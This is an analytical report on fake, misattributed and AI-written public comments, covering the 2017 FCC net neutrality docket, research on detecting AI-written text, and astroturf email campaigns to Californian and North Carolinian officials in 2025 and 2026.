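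The model generated 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them, picked the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant, and had a program submit them over four days. The site began refusing submissions from his computer after 897, so the program sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. His comments made up 55.3 percent of the 1,810 the site received. He told the agency on the first working day after the comment period closed and withdrew them all. He estimated that the operation would cost less than $100.

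Agencies ask the public for accounts of their experience, and some of the comments contained invented ones. One was written as if by a social worker who had helped families in Idaho for 35 years, and another as if by a diabetic parent worried about paying for medicine.

Weiss then showed 100 of the comments, half of them from his program, to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. He counted only the 108 workers who passed a test with more obvious examples. They sorted 49.63 percent of the comments correctly, about what guessing would give. They recognised 31 percent of the machine's comments as machine-written and 67 percent of the others as human, which means they labelled about two thirds of each group human.

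Weiss concluded that human inspection cannot tell AI-written comments from human ones, but his test was easier for generated comments to pass than real inspection would be. He had already discarded the worse half of the output he read. The workers who judged the comments spent about 13.5 seconds on each and saw it in isolation, while agency staff can compare it with the rest of the docket. Some real commenters had also left "[Insert Comment Here]" in a template, which made the task harder because readers took these comments for a machine's. Still, the test shows that the site accepted a thousand invented comments and that a quick reader would probably have missed them, even though the model that wrote them is tiny by today's standards.

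### Human readers since 2020

Readers in later studies have mostly done little better. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to recognise AI-written self-descriptions and were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55 percent. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) describes a test in which applied linguists failed to pick out AI-written research abstracts. Most of the studies in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, also found accuracy close to chance. In one of them, university lecturers recognised 57 percent of AI texts and 64 percent of human ones.

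People who use language models for writing every day are an exception. They identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and can point to the features that distinguish it. Legislative aides who draft with a chatbot every day may belong to this group, but that is a guess, since these studies tested crowd workers, lecturers and clinicians, not legislative staff.

Some differences between AI-written and human messages may be visible only across many of them. *DOCKET* (2026), which presents a dataset of 42.3 million federal comments and a test for language models, found that models write comments that sound like the public's. But the models mostly repeated claims made by government and industry commenters, and rarely those made by unions, advocates or individuals. An analyst might notice this skew by comparing whole dockets.

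### Detection software

Software now does much better than most readers. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compares general-purpose language models with Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, on 36,427 documents. The models received one text at a time and a standard set of instructions, with no web access. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97 percent of the entirely AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, but the general-purpose models, which come from other companies, did just as well. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 55 percent on a smaller sample.

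Letters to officials are harder to classify than these texts, which averaged 751 words and included essays, news, fiction and academic writing. A constituent's email is often much shorter, so a detector has less text to work with. Among news articles published after the models' release that Pangram classified as human, the general-purpose models flagged between 0.5 and 5 percent as AI-written. Some of those flags may be correct, since a newer model could have written the articles.

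Detection is also harder when a person supplies the ideas and a model writes or polishes the prose. In these cases, the best models recognised the AI prose only about 80 percent of the time. They were better at identifying the source of the ideas, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed them to a person 99 percent of the time. If the nurse had asked a chatbot to turn her notes on the closed clinic and the seventy-mile drive into a letter, a good detector might classify the prose as AI-written and the ideas as hers. But many of the test texts were complete human documents that a model had reworked, so these results may not apply to a constituent who types one line and lets the model supply the reasons. No detector can tell from the text alone whether the sender exists or lives in the district.

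Older detectors made serious mistakes with some groups of writers. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. At least one detector labeled 89 of the essays as AI-written, and all seven mislabeled the same 18. Current tools are far more accurate overall, but an office with many immigrant constituents would want to test a detector on their letters before relying on it.

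Small error rates matter because offices and agencies handle so many messages. A detector that wrongly flags 2 percent of human-written letters will flag about 200 out of every 10,000. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated.

| False-alarm rate | Human letters flagged out of 10,000 |
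|---|---|
| 0.01% (Gemini 4 Carbon on benchmark texts) | 1 |
| 0.5% (lowest rate on recent news articles) | 50 |
| 2% | 200 |
| 5% (highest rate on recent news articles) | 500 |

For a House office that gets 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week, 10,000 letters is seven to ten weeks of mail. A detector's flags are less reliable when less of the mail is AI-written. Suppose 500 AI letters arrive along with 10,000 human ones, and the detector catches 97 percent of the AI letters. It will flag 485 AI letters and 200 human ones, so about three in ten flagged letters are by people. If 5,000 AI letters arrived instead, only about one in 25 flagged letters would be by a person.

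### How much of the mail is AI-written

Detectors are better suited to estimating the AI share of a large collection than to judging individual letters, because researchers can measure how often a detector wrongly flags text from before ChatGPT and subtract that rate from the estimate. Pew Research Center ran two Pangram models on 62,370 web pages and found that they agreed on 96 percent and disagreed on about 2,500 pages. Pew considers the tool useful for tracking overall trends but cautions against treating the label on any one page as definitive.

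The method can also estimate how much of a collection is AI-written without judging each text. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) did this for consumer complaints, among other kinds of text. The researchers used complaints from 2021 as the human sample and made an AI sample by having a model condense complaints and expand them again into full text. They then calculated which mixture of the two best matched later complaints. As an invented example, if a word appears in 1 percent of human complaints, 5 percent of AI ones and 1.72 percent of new ones, the AI share is about 18 percent.

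A study included in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated that 18 percent of the text in financial complaints was written with the help of language models by late 2024. Growth seemed to have levelled off by then, either because everyone who wanted to use the tools already did or because newer models had become harder to detect. The figure is two years old, and it covers complaints about banks and lenders, which are more like casework than like letters about a bill.

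Court filings show a similar rise. *The New Pro Se* (2026) scored complaints filed in US federal courts by people without lawyers, using features such as even sentence lengths and words that chatbots overuse. Some complaints scored high even before ChatGPT existed, so the researchers counted only the increase above that level, which was substantial.

Estimates of how many public comments are AI-written vary widely. In *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes*, the vendor Originality.ai ran its own detector on 707 comments sent to the Education Department in 2025 and flagged 215 as likely AI. It excluded 417 comments under 100 words. If AI wrote none of those, the share falls from 30 to 19 percent. The vendor also argues that comments on personal subjects such as loan forgiveness were less likely to be AI-written, but it reports only the share of AI comments that mention each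 subject. Supporting that claim would require the same figures for human comments.

The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, found much less AI writing in two proceedings at the Federal Communications Commission. Its post *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, which Claude wrote from a researcher's prompts, reports that Pangram classed 131 of 144 comments as fully human and only two as fully AI. The proceedings were technical, and most commenters were companies, trade associations and advocacy groups, whose lawyers may have less use for a chatbot than a student borrower does. The two studies also used different detectors, so their figures don't contradict each other.

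One of the filings in between came from Embratel, a Brazilian satellite operator. Pangram scored it in 17 overlapping stretches. The opening stretches, which included the company's arguments on foreign ownership and financial guarantees, scored 4 percent or less for AI. Most of the later ones, on subjects such as reporting requirements, scored above 50 percent. The post's explanation is that lawyers wrote the parts that needed their expertise and used AI for the more routine ones.

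## How did millions of fake comments reach the FCC in 2017?

Fake comments were a serious problem for officials before language models could write convincing ones. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and internet services, received millions of fake comments on a single proposal. This was two years before Max Weiss sent his thousand comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan.

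In May 2017, under President Trump, the FCC proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must not block or slow particular websites or charge them for faster delivery. The agency had adopted the rules in 2015, under President Obama, by placing internet providers under Title II of the Communications Act, the part of the law that governs telephone companies. The industry sued to stop the rules and lost. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the proposal before it voted for repeal on December 14.

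The office of New York's attorney general investigated these comments and published its findings in May 2021. It concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported for the Associated Press. The fakes came from both sides of the dispute:

| Who filed them | Position | Comments | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors for a broadband industry campaign | For repeal | More than 8.5 million | Real people who had not agreed |
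| A 19-year-old in California | Against repeal | More than 7.7 million | Invented |
| Unidentified | Against repeal | More than 1.6 million | Unclear, many with foreign addresses |

### One sentence, 7.6 million times

The 19-year-old was a college student, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The student must have used a program to file 7.7 million comments, but the program did not have to write anything new. In a fact sheet on the repeal, the FCC counted 7,568,949 copies of one sentence, which began "I am in favor of strong net neutrality". The copies carried only 50,508 different combinations of name and street address, an average of about 150 copies each. The number of copies is so close to 7.7 million that most of them were almost certainly the student's.

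The email addresses were suspicious too. Jessica Rosenworcel, an FCC commissioner who wanted the agency to investigate, wrote in a statement attached to a December 2018 FCC ruling that nearly eight million comments came from domains associated with a website that generates throwaway addresses. She also wrote that about half a million came from Russian email addresses. Those addresses are weak evidence of Russian involvement, because anyone can open an account with a Russian provider.

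### How the contractors made up consent

The fake comments supporting repeal were harder to spot because most of the people named on them existed. They came from a $4.2 million campaign by Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T, Comcast and the main trade associations for cable and wireless companies. Investigators obtained internal documents showing that the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. This was astroturfing, meaning paid or organised activity made to look like spontaneous public opinion.

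To find supporters, the campaign used lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details and sell them to other businesses. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the firms were supposed to recruit people with advertisements and prizes, such as gift cards and sweepstakes entries. People who agreed would supply their names and addresses, and the campaign could then file comments on their behalf. If the firms had followed this plan, the comments would have come from people who had agreed to send them, but they would still have been weak evidence of how strongly those people felt, since some would have signed for the gift card.

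Nearly every lead generator did not ask people for consent. Instead, the firms used names and addresses they already had and reported that the people had consented. The resulting comments were misattributed, meaning that someone filed them in the names of people who had not written or approved them.

In one case, there were two firms between Broadband for America and the small Californian advertising company that was supposed to find the supporters. The first was a political consultancy, and it had subcontracted the work to the second. The advertising company reported that its online ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*, none of them had agreed. The company had copied about 1.4 million names from records stolen in a data breach and posted online in 2016. For most of the others, it reused details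 it had supplied a year earlier for comments on a different FCC proposal. The attorney general's 2021 report did not name the company, but BuzzFeed News had already identified it as LCX Digital, which was among the firms that settled with New York in 2023.

Six firms reached settlements, three in 2021 and three in 2023:

| Firm | Fake comments or responses in this campaign | Payment |
|---|---|---|
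| Fluent | About 4.8 million | Share of $4.4 million |
| React2Media | About 329,000 | Share of $4.4 million |
| Opt-Intelligence | More than 250,000 | Share of $4.4 million |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient | More than 840,000 | $85,000 |

The numbers add up to more than 8.5 million, probably because of double counting. Ifficient passed on responses from other lead generators, some of which may have been firms in the same table. LCX paid almost seventeen times as much as Lead ID for the same number of fabricated responses. It had also fabricated more in other campaigns, which may explain part of the difference.

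The firms paid about $5 million in total, including for their work on other campaigns, and the broadband companies paid none of it. Investigators criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role, but found no evidence that the companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had not broken New York law. There were several contractors between the companies and the forgery, so each buyer could take the next firm's word that the people on the list had consented.

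Even without AI, Broadband for America spent only about 50 cents on each fake comment. Weiss estimated that his AI-written comments cost less than 10 cents each, but most of the 2017 fakes didn't require anyone to write new text.

### The same firms in other campaigns

Several of these lead generators had worked on other campaigns, and the attorney general's office found fraud in nearly all of that work. Between 2017 and 2018, LCX fabricated the responses behind about 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which oversees offshore drilling. Across all the campaigns investigators examined, the firms generated more than a million fake comments on other rules and more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to federal and state officials.

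The net neutrality campaign also sent more than half a million fake letters to Congress. If the letters were spread evenly, each of the 535 members would have received about 930, which is most of the contacts a House office gets in a normal week.

These letters may have been more dangerous than the comments to the FCC. An agency can ignore how many comments it gets on each side, but a congressional office may take little from its mail besides those totals. A letter under a real voter's name and address would also pass the office's check that the writer lives in the district. Nobody seems to have measured whether the letters affected any member's view, and a reply from an office might only have puzzled the constituent who received it.

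### What the FCC did with the comments

Before the vote, New York's attorney general warned that going ahead would "make a mockery" of the comment process, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Critiques of 2017 FCC Comment Process Also Apply to 2014*. Several senators asked for a delay, but the FCC voted on schedule.

In the repeal order, the FCC argued that the fake comments didn't matter because it had not relied on them. It said it had focused on comments about the legal and policy consequences of repeal and set aside "thousands" of identical or nearly identical statements of support or opposition, though its own fact sheet had counted millions. It also said the Administrative Procedure Act did not require it to verify commenters' identities. It declined to apply its rules against false statements to rulemaking, saying that disputes over who was telling the truth would discourage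 people from taking part.

Pai, the FCC chairman, made the same case to the senators in January 2018, writing that the agency does not decide "merely by tallying the comments on either side" and gives no extra weight to a comment because of who sent it. When people complained that someone had used their names, the agency invited them to file a statement in the public record.

This is a reasonable legal position, because an agency has to answer arguments and a bare "I support repeal" contains none. The repeal order is nearly 200 pages long and has over a thousand footnotes, so the agency clearly engaged with some commenters.

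But the FCC did use the total at least once. The National Hispanic Media Coalition, an advocacy group, had asked it to add consumers' informal complaints about internet providers to the official record. The agency refused, partly because it had already received "over 22 million comments" on how consumers saw the existing rules and thought the complaints were unlikely to reveal a problem that those had missed. About four fifths of those comments were fake, yet in the same paragraph the agency objected that most of the complaints had not been verified. It might well have refused even without the 22 million comments, because it had other reasons, such as that most of the complaints did not concern net neutrality and that the coalition was free to file them itself, which it did.

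The fake comments probably did not change the outcome. The FCC had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived, and Pai said he knew of no evidence that false names had affected the decision. An agency has reason to deny that fake comments swayed it, but the totals support him. About 9.3 million fake comments opposed repeal and 8.5 million supported it, and the agency repealed the rules anyway.

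### What the courts said

Opponents of the repeal challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In October 2019 the court declined to strike down the whole order (Justia, *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC*, 2019). It did strike down the part that barred states from passing their own net neutrality laws, and it sent the order back to the agency for failing to consider the effects on public safety, access to utility poles, and Lifeline, a programme that subsidises phone and internet service for people on low incomes (Benton Institute, *FCC's Net Neutrality Proceeding Too Narrow, Vague to Address Remand*).

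These faults were gaps in the agency's reasoning, unrelated to the forged names, and a single well-argued comment can point out such gaps. This suggests that one good filing about fire departments or utility poles could affect an agency's rule in court more than millions of forged comments or genuine form letters.

In 2020 another judge, Lorna Schofield, took the fakes more seriously when she ruled for The New York Times in a lawsuit against the FCC. The newspaper had asked the agency for data logs that might show who had sent the comments. The FCC refused, arguing that releasing the senders' internet addresses would invade their privacy, and the Times sued in 2018. According to Common Dreams (2020), Schofield found that the logs could help show whether the comment process was "vulnerable to corruption". She wrote that the process has failed if fraudulent comments drown out genuine ones.

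### What the genuine comments said

Removing the 17.8 million fakes leaves about 4.2 million comments. That is the most that could be genuine, since investigators may have missed some fakes. Many of these comments were form letters from advocacy campaigns, which real people had presumably signed.

The overall split was nearly useless for learning what the real commenters thought. If 90 percent of the 4.2 million real commenters wanted to keep the rules, about 59 percent of all comments, including the fakes from both sides, would favour keeping them. If only 10 percent of the real commenters wanted to keep the rules, the figure would still be about 44 percent.

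The individually written comments were much more one-sided. In 2017 Jeff Kao, a data scientist, grouped the comments by similarity and found about 800,000 that matched no template. He read a random sample of 1,000 and found only three that clearly supported repeal, which suggests that well over 99 percent of the people who wrote their own comments wanted to keep the rules.

Commenters, like letter writers, choose themselves, so this doesn't mean that 99 percent of Americans opposed the repeal. But 800,000 people composing their own comments is strong evidence that many opponents cared about it. That was probably the most useful thing an official could have learned about public opinion from the docket, but only after removing about 96 percent of the comments.

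### Mass, computer-generated and misattributed comments

The episode prompted two official studies. In 2019 staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published one of them, *Abuses of the Federal Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Process*. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, the staff found that agencies lacked processes for identifying fake comments and policies for dealing with them.

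The other study, *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), was for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure. It treats the three kinds of comment in its title separately, although a single comment can be all three.

A mass comment campaign is mostly a problem of volume. An agency that usually gets a few dozen comments on a rule may get thousands, nearly all with the same text. If real people chose to send them, nobody has deceived the agency, and staff can group the copies, read one, and note how many people signed it. The Technology Policy Institute pointed out that the criticisms of the 2017 docket also applied to the 2014 docket on the rules the FCC later repealed. Form letters dominated both, so repetition alone doesn't prove forgery.

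When comments are computer-generated, the number of comments may no longer match the number of people commenting. Software can write the text, file it, or both, so one student with a program can appear to be many people. Whether this harms the agency depends on what it wants from the comments. A sound argument about utility poles is just as sound if a program wrote it, and a real person may have used the program to express a real view. Invented accounts of personal experience, like those in Weiss's comments, are worse because they put false evidence into the record even if the agency never counts comments.

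A misattributed comment harms the person it names, who appears in a public record as supporting something they may oppose and may never find out. Removing duplicates or detecting AI wouldn't solve the problem, because the text can be sensible and written by a human. ACUS's recommendation, summarised in its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*, advises agencies to let people report a comment filed falsely in their name and ask for its removal. That goes further than the FCC's offer to add a statement to the record, but it still depends on people searching for their own names in a docket they may never have heard of. Probably few of the millions impersonated in 2017 did so.

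The broadband campaign submitted a large volume of comments under false names. The student used automation to submit repetitive comments, but under invented identities that didn't impersonate anyone in particular, so there was usually nobody to complain.

### How the fakes came to light

In May 2021 the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that people had detected the attack because it was "relatively crude". They warned in their essay, *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, that AI would make it possible to produce convincing comments in bulk.

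They are clearly right about the student, whose comments anyone could find by sorting the docket for identical text. Some of the fakes supporting repeal were a little more sophisticated. Kao found more than 1.3 million built from one template. A program had swapped in synonyms so that few comments matched word for word, but the sentences made the same points in the same order, and his software grouped them together. A current language model could give every comment its own argument, length and tone, which would make this kind of grouping far less reliable.

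Investigators could tell from repeated text that a campaign had organised the comments, but to show that the people named on them had never agreed, they needed the contractors' records, which they could compare with the list stolen in a data breach. Even if LCX had given each of its 1.5 million names a unique and persuasive letter, the names would still have matched that list. But the FCC had only the docket, and took the view that it had no duty to check who the commenters were.

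## What have AI-assisted campaigns done to public comment since 2025?

In 2025 and 2026, officials and reporters in California and North Carolina contacted some of the people named on messages to local government, and several said they had sent nothing. News coverage has mostly presented these cases as AI arriving in public comment. In some cases there is fairly good evidence that people's names were used without their consent, but the evidence that a language model wrote the messages is weak.

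### Gas heaters in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules about gas furnaces and water heaters, which emit smog-forming nitrogen oxides. The rules would have set targets for electric models, rising from 30 percent of sales in 2027 to 90 percent in 2036. They would also have charged the industry a fee on each gas model, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. People could still have bought gas appliances. The district expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths.

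On June 6 the board rejected the rules 7 to 5, after receiving more than 20,000 emails against them. In early 2026 the Los Angeles Times used public records to trace those emails to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The newspaper identified Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, as the person behind the campaign. Its report is also available in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

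South Coast AQMD's online list of letters shows how much the campaign changed the totals. It includes two large batches against the rules, 9,331 emails in March 2025 and 14,369 three days before the vote. The list doesn't name the platform that sent them, but no other batch is nearly large enough to account for CiviClick's emails. The other batches listed from the end of December 2024 onward contain about 5,900 letters for the rules and 2,700 against. With the two large batches included, opponents lead by more than four to one.

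Supporters of the rules had campaigns too, including two batches of 936 and 624 letters from the Sierra Club, an environmental group. The 23,700 emails in the two large batches may have come from far fewer people, because the district amended its proposal halfway through and Klink has said that he then had to repeat the whole exercise.

### Five answers

District staff found some of the emails odd. Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* (Canary Media, March 2026) that several emails under different names came from the same CiviClick address. This may be innocent, since a platform may send mail on its users' behalf. Another email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that the district itself had written.

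Staff then contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Five answered. Two said they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it.

Three denials among five replies can't be used to estimate the share of supposed senders who had sent nothing. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They were almost certainly not a random sample, because 97 percent of the people contacted chose not to reply or never saw the message. People who were alarmed to find their name on a letter may have been keener to answer than people who had sent one and forgotten about it, while someone who had never heard of the rules might have taken the district's message for a scam and deleted it. The check establishes only that at least three of the 172 people contacted denied sending an email and at least two confirmed it.

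Asking the same question of people named on supporting letters would also have helped. Some people who really signed a campaign letter will have forgotten it months later, and the supporters' answers would have given an idea of how many.

### What the campaign's organisers say

Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, described their work in a sponsored Campaigns and Elections interview, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. They were advertising their services, so they had reason to exaggerate the campaign's effect. Klink said he needed "real emails from real voters", and that CiviClick had guaranteed results and reached its targets early in both rounds. Clevinger said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database.

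If that is right, about one person in 25 responded, or fewer if some people wrote in both rounds. Such a rate is possible for a list of past campaign participants. But a client who pays for a guaranteed number of messages gives the supplier a reason to reach that number whether or not enough people agree. The lead generators of 2017 had the same incentive. None of this shows that CiviClick or anyone working for it invented a sender, and Klink says the campaign made it easy for constituents to voice their own concerns.

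Nobody outside the campaign knows whether AI wrote the emails. Futurism found that CiviClick advertises an "AI powered automatic message generator" with "auto-randomizing" text and unlimited subject lines. Clevinger told Takemura that the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages but did not use them in this campaign. In the sponsored interview, though, he credited the campaign's success partly to "personalized 1-to-1 messages" in place of form letters. Personalising 20,000 emails by hand seems implausible, but the company could have done it without a language model, for example by letting senders choose from a menu of reasons. The district examined the emails' language and metadata and found them suspicious but, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, did not conclude that AI had written them.

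Who paid for the campaign is also unknown. Clevinger said that Klink raised the money, and Klink did not answer when the Los Angeles Times asked where it came from or how much the campaign cost. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra had an interest in the result because it owns the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas), which opposed the rules, but that doesn't show that Sempra paid for the emails.

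### Whether the emails decided the vote

The Los Angeles Times reported that the emails "almost certainly" influenced the board, citing people inside the agency, who said an ordinary agenda item gets only a handful of comments. Klink thinks CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference". That is possible, because the vote was close. Twelve of the 13 members voted, seven of them against, and the rules would have passed if two opponents had changed sides.

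However, the board was under pressure from many directions, and some of it probably weighed more than email:

- Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups against the rules. Many board members are themselves local elected officials, who would have heard these objections from colleagues.
- In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles, warned that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. The district received a letter from the Justice Department the day before the vote. In 2023 a federal appeals court had already struck down a ban on gas in new buildings in Berkeley.
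- SoCalGas and allied groups had been lobbying for months. The utility told Floodlight, in *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades*, that such outreach is a regular part of any rulemaking. In Earthjustice's *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Healthy Air Standards*, supporters complained that industry had got the proposal substantially weakened well before the vote.
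- About 250 people joined the board meeting, in person or online, to speak for or against. Legal Planet's *Why Do Heat Pumps Have a Bad Rap?* (2025) describes dozens of critics at the hearing, among them estate agents and chamber of commerce lobbyists.

Without the emails, the board would still have heard a lot of opposition, much of it from clearly real people and organisations. The emails may have made that opposition look more popular than it was. Showing that they changed the result would require at least one board member's account of how they were used, and the district's spokeswoman would not say whether the campaign had any influence. The reprinted article's headline, that AI-generated comments swayed the decision, goes beyond the evidence on both points.

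### Eighty-five emails in the Bay Area

A smaller campaign near San Francisco provides better evidence of forgery because reporters could check a larger share of the messages. The Bay Area Air District has its own rule that will eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Its board members received emails urging them to require more studies of the economic effects of new regulations. The emails came through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI.

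The Energy and Policy Institute, a group that monitors utilities and fossil fuel companies, obtained 85 of these emails through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle then confirmed that at least 10 were sent without the named person's consent, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, one of the 10, told the newspaper, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter." That is at least one email in nine, and the true share could be higher because reporters may not have reached everyone.

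The emails went straight to board members and not into the public record, so nobody else could check or answer them until the records request. The Sierra Club, which supports the district's rules, says the emails also rested on a false premise, because the law already requires the district to study the economic effects of its rules.

The Common Sense Coalition, an industry association, organised this campaign with backing from the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron. Green (2026) reported in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, published by the environmental news site DeSmog, that the Council had paid the software company. She also found in lobbying disclosures that Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council did not tell her what the money was for. The payment can't easily explain the 85 emails, because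 the Chronicle had published its findings in March, before that quarter began, but the Council was still campaigning on the rules when it received the money.

On November 4, 2026, the district's board delayed the start of the water heater rule from 2027 to 2028 and exempted some low-income owners and buildings with serious space or wiring constraints. Green presents the delay as a response to local opposition that turned out to be partly manufactured. But according to the Bay Area Air District's *Building Appliances* page, staff had presented options for making the rule more flexible to a board committee in April 2025, drawing on a working group of more than 40 invited members, so the 85 emails are unlikely to have been the main cause of the delay.

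### A pipeline in North Carolina

In July 2025 the seven commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, began receiving emails supporting a local gas pipeline expansion by the energy company Williams. One commissioner, Dan Besse, counted between 1,000 and 1,500. Soraghan (2025), in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*, reported that the messages were nearly identical and arrived at all hours, including 3 a.m., and that one came from an address beginning with "sexdemon".

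Besse and the board's chair, Don Martin, replied to a few of the senders, which the FCC could hardly have done with 22 million comments. The people who answered said they hadn't sent any email. Martin told a Williams representative at a public meeting that they "didn't know who Transco was," referring to the pipeline, and wanted to know why he was writing to them.

The representative, Mike Atchie, said that Williams had asked "groups" that support natural gas to contact officials. He apologised and said the company had asked the groups to stop. When Besse asked whether the senders had agreed to this particular message, Atchie replied that they opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". A Williams spokesperson later told Soraghan instead that each resident had completed the steps on a web page and sent the message personally, and suggested that some people might have forgotten.

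If Atchie was right, the senders fall somewhere between supporters and victims of forgery. Someone who once ticked a box in favour of reliable energy may well support a pipeline, but that person did not approve this email and may never have heard of the project. The comment is therefore misattributed, and the commissioners could learn nothing from it about the person's view of the route or the safety risks. A company could still truthfully tell an investigator that everyone on its list had opted in.

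CiviClick delivered these emails too. Clevinger told Soraghan that the company "does not run campaigns for anyone" and is only a conduit, working here for a third party he couldn't name. But in the sponsored interview about California, he said his staff planned the outreach and contacted people in the company's own database. The company may have played different roles in the two campaigns, but his general claim is hard to reconcile with the interview.

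The Forsyth campaign failed locally. In August the commissioners, four Republicans and three Democrats, voted unanimously to ask federal regulators to deny the permit unless the company resolved their safety and environmental concerns. Besse said the sloppy emails had not caused the result but had not helped, and he wondered whether the company was as careless about maintenance. The county could not stop the project, and in December the North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality (2025) issued the water quality certification the expansion needed, with conditions.

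| | Southern California | Bay Area | Forsyth County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | CiviClick | Speak4 | CiviClick |
| Messages | More than 20,000 | 85 obtained | 1,000 to 1,500 |
| Denied sending one | 3 of 5 who answered | At least 10 | A few who were asked |
| Evidence that AI wrote the text | Company offers such tools, denies using them here | Company advertises AI | None |
| Decision | Rules rejected | Rule delayed a year | Resolution against the pipeline |

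The main dispute in all three places is about consent. A language model can write a plausible letter but can't supply the name and address of a willing local resident, so the campaigns needed lists of people, as the broadband industry's contractors did in 2017. Better writing software would make the emails harder to recognise as a group. Besse might have been less suspicious of 1,000 letters that were all different, but he could still have caught them by replying.

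### Calls for an investigation

New York's attorney general could prove forgery in the FCC case because investigators obtained the contractors' records. No investigator has published comparable records from CiviClick or Speak4. In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the Southern California emails, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026). They made a similar request about the Bay Area in March. Takemura reported that no formal investigation had begun by mid-March.

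Twenty-two state and local officials then asked Bonta and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns. Sierra Club's press release about their letter, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, presents it as fact that more than 20,000 comments were "AI-generated", although it also says the letter's purpose is to find out what happened. No prosecutor appears to have announced an investigation since.

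Officials elsewhere have reported similar messages. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, mentions seemingly fake feedback against renewable energy in several US communities. It also mentions calls in Ohio for a crackdown. Bloomberg, as quoted by Political Wire, found that proposed energy projects and environmental rules had drawn large numbers of comments, many produced with automation or AI.

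### People who ask for help

Many people now openly use software to write to officials on their own behalf. One of the largest American services is Resistbot, which works by text message or on the web. A user pastes in a bill number or a news article, and the service drafts a letter and delivers it to the user's representatives by email, fax or post. The service advertises "No Research, No Writing Required". People can also sign a letter that someone else started.

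Resistbot's home page, *Write to Your Elected Officials in Minutes*, lists 54.7 million letters sent and 10.2 million users. One message can go to several officials, and a message to two senators and a representative would presumably count as three letters. If every message were counted that way, the average user would have sent fewer than two. The total includes letters that people wrote themselves, so it doesn't show how many the software drafted.

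These letters are genuine. The nurse who opposes cuts to rural clinics could paste in the bill number, read the draft and send it under her own name, and her representative would correctly learn that a constituent is against the bill. But unless she added them, the letter would leave out the clinic that closed and the seventy-mile drive for insulin, because they aren't in the bill. It would also have taken her a minute instead of an evening, and an aide couldn't tell from the letter whether she would have spent the evening if she had needed to.

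Other services require even less of the user. Planning Magazine describes a British one that lets a person register an objection to housing projects, then automatically sends it to every project under review. That may suit someone who opposes all new housing, but a planning officer who receives the objection can't assume the sender has looked at the site.

### Are people filing more?

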